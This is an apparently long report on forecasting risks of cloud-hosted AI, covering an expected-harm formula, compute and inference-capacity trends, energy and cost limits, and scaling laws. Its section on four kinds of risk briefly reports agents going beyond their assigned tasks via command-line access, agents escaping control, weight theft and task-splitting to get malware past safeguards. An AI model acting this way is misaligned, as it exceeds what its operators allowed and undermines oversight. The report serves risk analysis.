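# Forecasting the risks of cloud-hosted AI five, ten and twenty years ahead

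## What cloud deployment is and what a forecast of its risks must predict

Cloud deployment of an AI model means running the model in data centres and giving people or programs access to it over a network. Most people who use advanced AI use it this way, typing into a web page or phone app and getting answers from a model on distant machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. Cloud deployment leaves the companies that run the models with a good deal of control after release, but it also makes a very large number of users depend on the same few companies. A forecast of the risks for 2031, 2036 or 2046 must account for both.

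### How a hosted model works

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights whenever the output misses the target. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, then fits the model for use, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Engineers measure training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

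The developer stores the finished weights on its own or rented servers. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a brief from the US think tank the Atlantic Council (2026), lists the services involved, which allocate processors, store the training data and weights, keep logs, and control access. Other programs run on top of these services to load the model, add capacity as demand grows, and receive requests through gateways. The model reads each request as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an answer token by token. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The model is hosted because its weights stay on the provider's servers while the customer receives the answer.

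Customers reach a hosted model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The model is also called by agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, so a single instruction from a person can set off a long series of calls. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial-compliance application in which one agent summarises employee data while another fetches supporting records. The cloud operator runs the machines, a different company controls the model, the enterprise writes the agents' logic, and outside firms supply tools such as a fraud-scoring service. Sensitive data passes through all of these parts, and no single party controls them all.

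The remaining callers are the developer's own staff, who may use a model that no customer can reach. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know much less about this internal deployment than about public releases, particularly about how developers make decisions about it. Public user counts will therefore miss some of the use that matters to a risk forecast.

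When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and those who run it on their own hardware send no requests to anyone else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places model access on a spectrum that runs from internal use only, through hosted and API access, to full release of weights, data and code. The important distinction on that spectrum is whether users can download the model. A host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), users and communities then become responsible for managing risk. Bengio and colleagues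 mention benefits of open weights too: users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and researchers without large budgets can study the model and adapt it to neglected languages.

The two categories overlap a little. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented data-centre server is also doing cloud deployment, but the company renting out the server has what little control there is.

### Four kinds of risk

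Customers can misuse a hosted model. For example, a criminal may get it to write malware by splitting the job into pieces that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have become harder but still sometimes work.

The model or its agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of a coding agent that uses its command-line access to change files outside the review it was meant to do. Goel also tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which went beyond its task in four of ten runs, typically by using the command line where simple reading and writing of files would have been enough. Ten runs of a deliberately exposed set-up can't give a rate for real deployments, but they illustrate that an agent with more authority than its task needs can cause this problem without an attacker or broken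 software. The most extreme cases in this category are agents that operate outside anyone's control.

A third danger is that someone steals the weights or takes over the infrastructure. An intruder who copies the weights out of a data centre can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere, so theft can make a hosted model close to an open-weight one without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

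Finally, many users can fail together because they depend on a few providers. If a hospital, a bank and a delivery firm buy three different products that all call the same model, one bad update to that model can stop all three at once. Using several providers only partly reduces this risk, because the providers share components. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a program escape the container meant to isolate it, and the Atlantic Council notes that such flaws reach customers whichever cloud they use.

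Slower changes, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, fall outside these four kinds. They may matter more, but they don't happen as separate, countable events.

### The expected-events formula

For events that one can count, a simple product organises the problem:

**expected harmful events a year = number of uses × chance of a harmful attempt or failure per use × share that safeguards miss**

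"Safeguards" covers whatever can stop an attempt or failure from causing harm: the model's own refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and human approval. A forecast must treat severity, meaning how bad each event is, separately.

Risk analysts use formulas similar to this product. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does the same for cyber attacks, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Both include severity in the product, which works when every harm has a price in dollars. Here it is safer to keep severity separate, because a total that mixes corrupted spreadsheets with a stolen frontier model would hide what one most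 wants to know. Insurers can do this with the compound Poisson process, which treats the number of losses and the size of each loss as separate random quantities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this process to AI.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose people and programs use a model a billion times a day and one use in a hundred million goes wrong. That makes ten failures a day. If safeguards catch 90% of them, one gets through each day, or 365 a year.

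For a single user this is an extremely safe product, with one missed failure per billion uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year, because the chances accumulate over people and time. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A hosted model that only just met the same limit per use would still fail about once a day at this volume.

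If the volume rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, a hundred failures get through each day, or 36,500 a year. To return to one a day, the failure rate has to fall a hundredfold, to one in ten billion uses. Alternatively, safeguards could improve until they catch 99.9% of failures, which would cut the missed share from 10% to 0.1%. Or the failure rate and the missed share could each fall tenfold. With safeguards unchanged, the failure rate must fall by about 60% a year to cancel a hundredfold rise over five years, about 37% a year over ten years, and about 21% a year over twenty. The failure rate must halve each time the volume doubles. If it falls more slowly than that, the yearly count of failures rises even though each use gets safer.

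A billion uses a day is a reasonable assumption. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day when the service had about 700 million weekly users, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*. Growth is harder to measure because it depends on what one counts. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put traffic through its model APIs at about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. But token counts mainly measure computing effort and grow faster than actual usage, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues. User counts understate growth in usage, because people use ChatGPT more often over time, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows. Using the same unit throughout matters more than which unit one chooses, because a failure rate per message is a poor guide to how often an agent will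 fail at a task that takes hundreds of calls.

The easiest mistake to make with the formula is to hold the chance per use constant while the volume grows. That may be a fair starting point for accidents, but it often isn't for misuse, because the number of attempts depends on how many people have bad intentions and what they think the model can do for them. If volume rises a hundredfold because agents take over routine office work, malicious attempts might hardly change, and the chance per use would fall without any improvement in safety. A more capable model could also attract people who would never have attempted misuse before.

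Missed failures may also come in clusters. A person who finds wording that defeats a filter will use it again and pass it on, so an average of one missed failure a day could mean months with almost none followed by a hundred or more in a week.

Exposure to theft and shared failures should not be measured in uses. For theft, the measure should be the number of attempted break-ins a year, and for shared failures, the number of critical components and how long each one runs. Both counts will be small next to a billion daily uses, and the risk depends mostly on how severe each event is.

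### Which evidence informs which factor

Hardly any study measures the whole product. Most inform one factor and leave a gap between their result and a number of harmful events.

| Kind of evidence | What it informs | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | Number of uses, as an upper limit | How much compute goes to inference, and how much each use needs |
| Scaling laws (fitted formulas relating a measured quantity to compute, data or model size) | Chance of failure per use; share that safeguards miss | Whether the laboratory measure tracks failures in real use |
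| Capability measurements | Severity; what a misuse attempt can achieve | Whether anyone tries, and against what defences |
| Statistical forecasts of rare failures | Chance of failure per use, at volumes too large to test | Whether test requests resemble real ones |
| Incidents and audits | Events that got past safeguards | How many uses lay behind them, and how many events went unseen |
| Security studies | Chance and severity of theft and shared failure | What attackers will choose to do |
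| Models of AI speeding up AI research | How long recent growth rates can last | Whether the assumed feedback exists at the assumed strength |
| Expert judgement | The whole product, or the odds of a particular future | A record of accuracy over such long periods |

The third factor probably has the weakest support. Anterola and colleagues represent access conditions with a multiplier, set at 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. They chose these values as illustrations, and they say their evidence is strongest for total cyber losses and weakest for how well the access conditions work.

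### Conditional forecasts and the three dates

A conditional forecast states what follows if some assumption holds. In a template from Murray and colleagues, if a model scores above a given level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A forecast of the risks "if compute and capability keep growing at recent rates" has the same form. It separates disagreement about whether growth will continue from disagreement about what continued growth would do, which people often confuse. Someone who gives continued growth a 30% chance, and a certain harm a 60% chance if growth continues, must give that harm at least an 18% chance overall. If growth stops, the conditional forecast remains untested because its assumption didn't hold.

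The condition means something different at each date, partly because errors compound. Suppose a quantity has recently doubled every year. Continued doubling multiplies it by 32 in five years, by about 1,000 in ten and by about a million in twenty. If the true yearly factor is 1.8 instead of 2, the five-year projection is too high by a factor of 1.7, the ten-year projection by 2.9 and the twenty-year projection by more than 8. These figures assume that the true rate stays constant.

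The forecast for 2031 depends largely on whether a current trend continues for a few more years. Some of the evidence is concrete, since companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, but Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could plateau, slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. By 2036 most of the relevant data centres would be ones that nobody has yet planned in detail, so the forecast depends on whether energy, data and money can support another five years of compounding growth. Assuming that recent rates continue until 2046 is closer to a thought experiment. ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so a twenty-year projection is about five times longer than the history of mass use it is based on. It also has to assume that people will still be sending requests to a few large providers.

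## Compute trends: how much AI data centres could run in 2031, 2036 and 2046

Every answer from a hosted model takes up time on a chip, so the chips in the world's data centres limit the number of uses in the expected-events formula. Most statistics on those chips come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development using company accounts, analysts' estimates, building permits and satellite images. These figures are uncertain by tens of per cent, and sometimes more, but they are far better than any available figures on how many people will try to misuse AI in 2036.

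### Four growth rates that are easy to confuse

Estimates that AI compute grows fivefold a year and that it grows two and a half times a year can both be correct, because people use "AI compute" to mean at least four different quantities.

The fivefold figure refers to the compute used in a single training run, which for the largest language models has grown by roughly 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x). The largest run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend has probably slowed. In a podcast recorded in 2025, the Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman attributed part of the past growth to longer training runs. Runs now last some months, and developers have little reason to extend them further, because a longer run delays the product and a later start allows them to use better chips and algorithms. Without the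 contribution from longer runs, growth falls to between 2.5x and 3x a year. The slowdown is hard to check, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has only limited data on closed models after early 2025.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip set off a surge. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

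Each year's sales add to the stock of compute already installed in data centres. In an older Epoch AI series, estimated in January 2026, the total stock has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. The stock can grow faster than sales, which are growing 2.5x a year, while it catches up with the surge of 2023, but not for long. It tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock will grow about 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, then settle at 2.5x a year.

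Inference capacity, the amount of output that the installed chips could produce, depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put its growth at 3.4x a year. The newest figure, from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, is 4.6x in a year for agentic inference capacity, compared with 2.6x for compute. It draws on a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips. It would be a mistake to project this single year's growth far ahead, because faster memory helps agents a great deal while memory is the bottleneck, but eventually arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

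Epoch AI's data show the computing power of the largest single site rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Planned sites would take it to 3.7 million by January 2028, doubling about every eight months. The growth rate here also depends on the period chosen. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew only 2.5x a year in Epoch AI's data, doubling about every nine months.

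| Series | Latest level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) | 5x since 2020, probably 2.5x to 3x now |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Doubling every nine months | 2.5x since 2024 |
| Installed inference capacity | 0.5 to 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone | 3.4x in the model of May 2026; 4.6x for agentic work in the latest year |
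| Largest single site | 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 | 3.3x since August 2024 |

These rates can't all continue, because some of the quantities are parts of others. In May 2026 the largest site held perhaps 2% or 3% of the world's AI computing power. If it kept growing 3.3x a year while the total grew 2.5x, it would hold all of the world's AI computing power by about 2040.

Inference capacity is the most relevant series for counting uses of AI. Training compute is more relevant to what models can do, and data centre size to how much a single theft or outage could affect.

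### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI calculated its May estimate from how the hardware works. It assumes that all of the roughly 3.4 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run only Kimi K2.6, which was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index. The model has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory. The chips work in racks of 72, and each user must receive at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that still feels acceptable.

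A rack first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and saves intermediate results in a store called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every later step. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about one millisecond per user. The rack also has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but one fetch serves all the users whose prompts are being processed at the time. With many users, arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast the rack can process prompts.

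The model writes the answer one token at a time, and it must fetch all 500 gigabytes again for each token. For a 1,000-token answer, these fetches take about 868 milliseconds in total, also shared among all the users in the batch. Each user adds about half a millisecond for reading their cache and about the same for arithmetic. The chips' arithmetic units are idle for much of this stage, waiting for data from memory.

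Operators can use the idle time to start reading the next batch of prompts. The rack then finishes a batch when it has completed either all the arithmetic or all the memory traffic, whichever takes longer. For a batch of B users:

**time per batch = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds**

The two expressions are equal at about 869 users. Below that number, extra users add little delay because they share the same fetches of the weights. Above it, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, so more users only make everyone wait longer. The limit falls quickly as prompts get longer, to about 130 users at 25,000 tokens. Operators can also have a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the bottleneck.

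In theory, this gives about 610,000 tokens a second per rack for the shorter prompts, but real hardware is slower. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that the chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That cuts the estimate by about a third, to 400,000 tokens a second per rack. All the Blackwell chips together could then write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 0.5 billion with 128,000-token prompts. Output falls fortyfold between the shortest and longest prompts because a rack with the longest prompts reads 128 tokens for every one it writes, and the arithmetic needed to relate those tokens to each other grows with the square of the prompt's length.

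To project this forward, Epoch AI uses the slower of two growth rates: 3.4x a year for arithmetic capacity and 4.1x a year for memory speed. Capacity for a model of this size therefore grows 3.4x a year at every prompt length. The newer chip-sales figure of 2.5x suggests that this rate is now somewhat high, at least for arithmetic.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out 60% of the world's computing power. It also treats each request as new, but agents reuse much of the text they have already read, so long-context work probably takes less computing power than the estimate assumes. Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Developers also need chips for research and training, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. The best hosted models are also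 probably larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's price per output token for GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger, even after allowing for OpenAI's profit margin.

The assumption of a fixed model size matters most over long periods. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. If even the low end of that range lasted, the number of agents with today's abilities would grow much faster than 3.4x a year. The number of agents running on the best model of the day might grow more slowly, because developers may use the extra compute to make that model larger.

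### From tokens to agents

An agent working on a large software project carries a long record of files, commands and earlier results, so the 128,000-token case is a reasonable stand-in for demanding agent work. In that case, 0.5 billion tokens a second is enough for about 14 million simultaneous streams of output at 35 tokens a second each. Five years of growth at 3.4x a year would raise that to about 6.5 billion streams, or roughly four for every five people alive today. Requests from coding agents are shorter on average, at around 25,000 tokens. At that length, the same chips could serve about 170 million streams at the end of 2025, and the same growth would raise that to 78 billion five years later.

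The chips could support more agents than streams, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish or a web page to load. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, has begun replaying real coding-agent sessions to measure directly how many agents a system can support per megawatt at acceptable speeds.

To illustrate how the number of streams could affect harm, suppose that one agent-hour in a hundred million ended in a serious failure that safeguards missed, a rate invented for this example. Fourteen million streams running day and night would produce about 125 billion agent-hours and 1,250 such failures a year. With 6.5 billion streams, there would be about 570,000 failures a year. To keep the yearly number of failures steady, developers would have to halve the rate of missed failures every seven months for five years, or every nine months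 if capacity grows 2.5x a year.

The first part of this chain is fairly firm. The 14 million figure could be wrong by several times, mostly because model sizes and prompt lengths are uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The later steps are much weaker because they depend on how many of the possible agents will actually run and how often they fail, neither of which can be determined from the hardware data.

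### Whether people will use it all

So far demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes had grown about 10x in a year, as had an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. That estimate came to 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. It counts the tokens that models read as well as those they write, so it is smaller relative to the capacity figures than it may seem. Google processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, of which perhaps 130 million were output.

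Demand can also be estimated from software engineers' use of AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to around a million output tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. A little under half of the world's about 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at rates between these two, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the Blackwell chips could not meet most of that range.

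The growth figure of 10x is unreliable because Google handles many requests with small models that use little compute, prompts are getting longer, and falling prices drive up volume. The direction is probably still right. Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours, and Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month, though they have unusually easy access to both the agents and the chips.

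If demand for AI computing keeps exceeding supply, prices will rise and everyday users will move to smaller models, while the largest models will be used for work that justifies their cost, such as coding. Forecasters could then estimate total use from chip supply more accurately than in a glut, because little capacity would stand idle. But failure rates measured on a provider's best model may not describe the model most people use.

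### What compounding does over twenty years

The table starts from the end of 2025, the date of the inference estimate, so its rows strictly refer to the ends of 2030, 2035 and 2045. The last column applies the 3.4x rate to the 14 million long-context streams.

| Years of growth | Factor at 2.5x a year | Factor at 3.4x a year | Long-context streams at 3.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (about 2031) | 98 | 454 | 6.5 billion |
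| 10 (about 2036) | 9,500 | 206,000 | 3 trillion |
| 20 (about 2046) | 91 million | 43 billion | 600 quadrillion |

Both rates come from the same institute in the same year, but projections based on them differ by a factor of almost five after five years and almost 500 after twenty.

### Power, money, chips and building time

Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten, which implies that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold each year. OpenAI's fleet has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, while its computing power grew 17-fold. As a starting point for projections, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits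 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of all AI chips in January 2026 at a little over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice that of New York City.

Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown 2.5x a year. The table assumes that the ratio between these growth rates holds, so each dollar buys almost 1.5 times as much compute as the year before.

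| Row | Power needed | Yearly spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 2.5x | 180 gigawatts | $14 trillion |
| 5 years at 3.4x | 840 gigawatts | $66 trillion |
| 10 years at 2.5x | 3,300 gigawatts | $200 trillion |
| 10 years at 3.4x | 71,000 gigawatts | $4,400 trillion |
| 20 years at 2.5x | 1.1 million gigawatts | $41,000 trillion |
| 20 years at 3.4x | 510 million gigawatts | $19 million trillion |

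The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. The first row would take about 5% of that, a huge but conceivable amount to add in five years, and the second would take about a quarter. Ten years at 2.5x would use nearly all of today's electricity, and twenty years at 3.4x would need about three times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better chips could change these numbers, but they would have to improve much faster than they have so far. To fit twenty years of growth at 2.5x into a tenth of today's electricity supply, engineers would have to slightly more than double computing per watt every year.

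Money is the tighter limit. Even the first row would cost $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current world output, and that figure rests on a generous spending assumption. AI chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the cost would be $26 trillion. Both ten-year rows would cost more than current world output.

The number of chips needed raises the same problem. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the combined computing power shipped doubled. If each chip drew the same power as today, growth of 2.5x a year would mean shipping about 15 million a quarter after five years, 260 million after ten and 87 billion after twenty, or about ten for every person alive. Individual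 chips will probably get bigger and draw more power, which would lower the count, but factories would still have to process far more silicon. The chips would also need far more memory, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Building time limits the 2031 figure less than one might expect. Builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so work on a data centre that opens in early 2031 needn't start before 2029. Chip factories and large power stations usually take longer, and companies will make most of the decisions that matter for 2031 in the next two or three years. In later years, the difficulty is the amount of building required. If computing power grows 2.5x a year, every two years of building must add more than five times the computing power of everything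 built before.

Installed AI computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, yearly spending then stays flat, and chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, capacity would be about 16 times its end-2025 level by the end of 2030, about 70 times by the end of 2035 and about 1,000 times by the end of 2045, ignoring chips that wear out. If spending instead tripled to $3 trillion a year by 2030, capacity would reach about 33 times its end-2025 level by the end of that year.

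Growth of roughly 16x to 100x by 2031 is therefore a sensible working assumption. On Blackwell-type capacity, that corresponds to between 230 million and 1.4 billion long-context streams, compared with 6.5 billion if growth continued at 3.4x a year. Inference capacity could grow somewhat faster than compute for a while. If agentic capacity outgrew compute for two more years by as much as it did in the past year, it would end up about three times as large as compute growth alone would imply.

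### Why growth should slow around 2030

Epoch AI's researchers have argued that scaling will probably continue until 2030, and also that it will soon become unsustainable. These positions are more compatible than they seem.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* makes the case that current trends will continue. If they do, the data-centre clusters that train the most advanced models would cost more than $100 billion by 2030, draw gigawatts of power, and support training runs of about 10^29 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for a run of that size. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the subject, commissioned the study, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

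Training compute would have to grow 200-fold, or about 2.9x a year, to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 10^29 in 2030. That is well below the historical 5x a year and close to the rate Sevilla and Edelman expected once training runs stopped getting longer. The cost doesn't look far-fetched either. The site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

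The study considers several things that could stop the trend. More compute might no longer improve models, but the study finds no clear evidence of this. Developers might run out of training text, but the public supply lasts until at least 2027 and they can generate more with AI. Electricity is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, and solar power with batteries, or gas plants that bypass the grid, could add supply quickly after that. Investors might balk at the cost, although AI companies' revenue would justify the spending if it kept growing at its recent pace. Developers could rely on more efficient algorithms instead, but algorithms have been improving all along without reducing demand for compute.

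The sixth possibility is that developers move compute from training to inference. According to the study, this is unlikely to slow training, because the two have received similar amounts of compute and better models create more demand for inference. If a shift did slow the growth of training runs, it would also speed up growth in the number of uses, so slower growth in training compute wouldn't necessarily mean slower growth in exposure to risk.

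The argument for a slowdown comes from Epoch AI's analysis of who uses the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of operating AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest went to other developers, open-weight models, social media recommendation systems and other uses. Leading developers could therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of existing supply. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they hold about 80% after five years and cannot keep outgrowing the industry at that rate for much longer.

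More recent data suggest that the supply of chips will limit the leading developers sooner. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's entry of November 2026, while the computing power of chips sold grows only 2.5x. If the two companies together quadrupled their compute each year while the world total grew 2.5x, their share of that total would rise from 20% to 100% in about three and a half years, around the middle of 2029. They won't reach 100%, because other buyers will outbid them for some of the chips. But by about 2030 the leading developers' compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. For it to keep growing 4x a year, the world's AI spending would then have to more than double annually from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

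Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, in line with an earlier projection. Epoch AI's summaries also report that in June 2026 these companies' combined spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing or outside investors. The summaries also include an August case study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both findings can be true if money is available for the next two years and uncertain after that. Developers might also pause training or deployment for safety reasons, which chip forecasts don't take into account.

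If growth in compute slows around 2030, the number of agents would keep rising, but more slowly, because companies would keep the chips they had bought and add better ones. The years before the slowdown may be more dangerous for any single provider, because its volume can grow faster than the world's chip supply while it gains market share. Safeguards that take three years to develop would have to work at 27 times the original volume if the provider's compute triples each year, and at 64 times if it quadruples.

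### After 2035

Sevilla and Edelman tried to extend the trends to 2040 in their podcast. They thought economic growth of 10% a year by 2035 was possible, and joked that economists would find this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. One of them said that "by 2040, we are at the point where my forecasting fails".

Growth of that kind would help to pay for more compute, but it wouldn't make the ten-year rows of the table realistic. If the world economy began growing by 10% a year now, it would be about 2.6 times its present size after a decade. If compute grew by 2.5x a year over the same decade, it would still cost around 70% of world output. At 3.4x a year, it would cost many times world output.

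For 2036, the flat-spending figure of about 70x is easier to defend than 9,500x, though the true figure could be much higher than 70x if AI raises incomes or helps engineers design much better chips. For 2046, even the flat-spending figure assumes twenty more years of steady improvement in chips. Nobody knows how to power or pay for the amount of computing implied by that year's figures of 91 million and 43 billion. Reaching them would require a change in the economy itself, most plausibly through AI that speeds up research and builds much of its own infrastructure. There would then be little reason to expect growth to follow either of the rates measured in 2026.

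## Scaling-law experiments: what more compute does to capability and to safety

More compute lets a provider answer more requests and lets a developer train a more capable model. Researchers describe how capability grows with compute using fitted formulas called scaling laws. The best-tested scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word in a text, which is only distantly related to the number of harmful events in 2031.

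### How researchers fit and extrapolate a scaling law

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual measure of its error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. An error of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%, and an error of 1.9 to about 15%.

Researchers train many small models with different amounts of compute, measure each model's error on text it hasn't seen, and look for the three numbers that make this formula fit best:

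**error = floor + a × compute^(−b)**

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error, and b determines how fast it shrinks. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible error falls along a straight line. Researchers extrapolate by extending that line to a training run that nobody has done yet.

If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A thousandfold increase applies that factor three times, cutting the reducible error by about 29%. Halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

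### The laws of 2020 and 2022

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. They found that error fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice the data.

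Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

**error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28**

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade one against the other. DeepMind researchers concluded that both should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per weight. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but had used about the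 same compute on much less text.

If N and D both grow as the square root of compute, the two terms shrink with exponents of 0.17 and 0.14, or about 0.15 together. That is three times Kaplan's 0.05, but it applies only to the part of the error above Hoffmann's floor, while Kaplan's law has no floor and its exponent applies to the entire error. Suppose both start from an error of 2.7 (the teams used different text, so this is only an illustration). After a thousandfold rise in compute, Kaplan's law gives 1.9 and Hoffmann's gives about 2.05. After a millionfold rise, Kaplan's gives 1.35, which is below the floor in Hoffmann's formula. Two fits can give similar errors over the range that anyone has tested even if only one of them has a floor.

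The fitted numbers are also less reliable than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed some of Hoffmann's data and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. They also found that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs.

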